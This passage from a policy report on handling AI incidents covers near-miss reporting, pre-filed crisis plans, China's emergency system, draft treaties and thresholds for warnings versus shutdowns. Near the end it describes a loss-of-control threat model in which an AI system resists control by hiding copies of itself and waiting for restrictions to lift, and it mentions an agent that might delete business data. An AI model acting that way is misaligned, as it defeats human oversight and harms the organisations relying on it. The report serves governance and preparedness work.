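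Ortega's definition includes near misses, which most current laws leave out. It also gives a company's staff a clearer question, because they compare the event with what the company has already claimed instead of judging whether it "could plausibly" lead to a disaster.

Companies could evade the rule by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk. However, people may disagree about whether an event weakens a broad claim, which brings back some of the vagueness, and Ortega leaves the standard of evidence open. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it might have missed the breaches that began in internal tests. Ortega accepts that the government could extend it to models in internal use.

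A national agency is one of the easier proposals to adopt because it needs no foreign approval. But it would help other countries only if it shared its warnings with them.

### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies explain in advance how they would respond to a set of possible crises. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Each organisation would then file a plan stating what event would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expected the other to shut down a dangerous model.

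Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to government contracts and publicly owned computers. A company could also put down a deposit that it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger. The deposit would have to be large. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost a company $200 million, and the company sees a 50% chance that the authority would notice a broken promise. On cost alone, a deposit below $400 million would not make the company keep its word.

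Promises without penalties have proved unreliable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 AI companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and publish their safety plans. Eight had not published a plan by the time of the review that Zhang and colleagues cite. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying it could not solve a collective problem alone.

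Governments are harder to bind, because the United States and China would not pay deposits to a common authority. They could still exchange short plans through their new channel, which in the earlier model of joining would give each a better idea of whether the other would act. However, each might worry that a published trigger would show its rival how far it could safely go. Pledges also did little to help the Magdeburg students who did not know where the danger began. A registry of plans would have the same limit, because it would not show at what point an AI system becomes dangerous.

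### China's emergency system

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, limiting the harm, and rebuilding. TC260 used the same phases in its AI guidelines. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers the authorities should watch for. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two phases need more detail. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and a written policy from each developer on what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold.

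China has restricted an AI system that had caused no known disaster. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate software by itself. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon limited its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

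The OpenClaw case counts against the idea that governments never act before a disaster. But Chinese officials were telling organisations under their own control not to use a product, which is much easier than stopping a leading Chinese company from developing one. They also didn't need any other country's agreement.

The Chinese system could still make joint action easier, because officials in different countries already worry about similar dangers. California's law, the European code and TC260's safety framework all mention loss of control, serious cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China could start their channel's list of incidents with these three dangers without adopting each other's laws. They would still have to agree on what each one means, as the argument over OpenAI's control of its agents shows.

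### Agreements that are ready before a crisis

Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements now and keep them until there is political support, as they did with the plan to phase down HFCs. Governments should settle the main obligations and technical terms in each draft, but divide it into separate parts so that they can use only those that fit the crisis. The draft could include "red lines" for unacceptable dangers. Crossing one would start an agreed procedure, such as sharing threat reports after someone uses AI to design a biological weapon.

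Chatham House would postpone questions about enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty. This makes it easier to begin, but governments are most likely to disagree on these questions, as the unfinished Pandemic Agreement shows. Chatham House accepts that even a finished draft will depend on political will at the time.

Rival governments may still want to help write an agreement before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues warn in their Chatham House recommendations that unprepared countries will have changes imposed on them after one. This is a good reason for a smaller state to take part, but a weaker one for the United States or China, which could refuse an agreement they disliked.

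Some preparations do not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. National governments could pass laws that give them emergency powers automatically under set conditions. These powers might let officials demand data from a company, impose temporary limits on an AI system and contact foreign counterparts. Chatham House wants courts and the public to be able to scrutinise such powers, because a government could otherwise use a minor incident as an excuse to extend its authority.

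### Technical bodies with a role in a crisis

Officials who receive an early report need people who can judge it. Chatham House recommends giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading companies. Their staff could form international teams to identify a threat, help contain it, and support joint attribution.

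Many institutes would need more staff and money. In July 2025 the chairs of the European drafting group backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They pointed to Britain's institute, which had recruited experts from leading companies by hiring quickly and offering unusually high salaries by government standards. An institute would also need a clearly defined role alongside the police, intelligence agencies and regulators, or they might argue over who was in charge while the incident spread.

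Chatham House would start with teams from allied countries, such as G7 or Five Eyes members, because they already trust one another with intelligence. Such teams would probably work faster than a global body, but China would have little reason to accept their conclusions about a Chinese model. A few Chinese and American experts who already knew one another could compare evidence before their governments made public accusations. Exchanges between technical specialists have already helped build agreement on AI "red lines" despite national differences.

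### Cheap warnings and expensive shutdowns

Governments need a lower threshold for warning other countries about an AI incident than for shutting down the AI service, because a warning costs far less. A single threshold would delay warnings or cause premature shutdowns. Suppose an incident would cause $10 billion of damage if the danger were real. A warning costs $100,000 in staff time and would prevent a tenth of the damage, while a shutdown costs $1 billion and would prevent nine-tenths. The warning is then worthwhile if the chance of a real danger is above 1 in 10,000, but the shutdown only if it is above about 1 in 9.

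A low threshold for issuing warnings would produce many false alarms, and officials might start to ignore the warnings. Officials could reduce this problem by stating in each warning how serious the incident seemed and how sure they were of its cause, as Gomez and colleagues recommend for AI's role in an incident. A high threshold for shutdowns would avoid most false alarms, but officials might not have enough evidence to act until after the damage was done.

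Some shutdowns could be automatic and cause little disruption. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately undermines human control. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Companies could prepare for this with circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and allow a quick restart, much as stock exchanges briefly halt trading after a sudden fall.

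A system that deliberately resists control might hide copies of itself or wait for people to lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that officials authorise increasingly strong measures. They might first isolate the system, then cut off data centres and networks, and in the worst case turn off power. They should restore normal service only after removing the threat. Some of these steps could do enormous harm, and any that extended into other countries would either need those countries' cooperation or violate their sovereignty.

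In the first hours, people may not know whether they face a fault or a hostile system. They may give a hostile system another chance to act if they mistake it for a fault and restart it quickly, or shut down services that hospitals need if they treat a fault as an attack. A circuit breaker that isolates one company's system is a reasonable first step in either case, but an automatic trigger should not be able to turn off a country's power.

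Sanctions are also a poor choice for an early, automatic response, because governments would first have to establish who was responsible, and automatic penalties discourage honest reporting. It would be better to reserve sanctions for concealed incidents.

Sharing information is the step rivals are most likely to accept, because it requires them to give up little and lowers the risk of a misunderstanding. A government may still withhold information to avoid embarrassment or protect a company.

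Governments could make sharing the default, much as the Iran procedure made the return of sanctions the default. Suppose a national agency had to send a short notice to other governments within 48 hours of a company reporting a loss of control, unless a named minister blocked it in writing. The notice could give the time, the type of system, the likely targets and the safest way to respond, and leave out commercial secrets. A minister could still block every notice, and no foreign government could check whether one was missing. But the minister would have to decide to withhold each notice, and might later have to explain that decision to the legislature.
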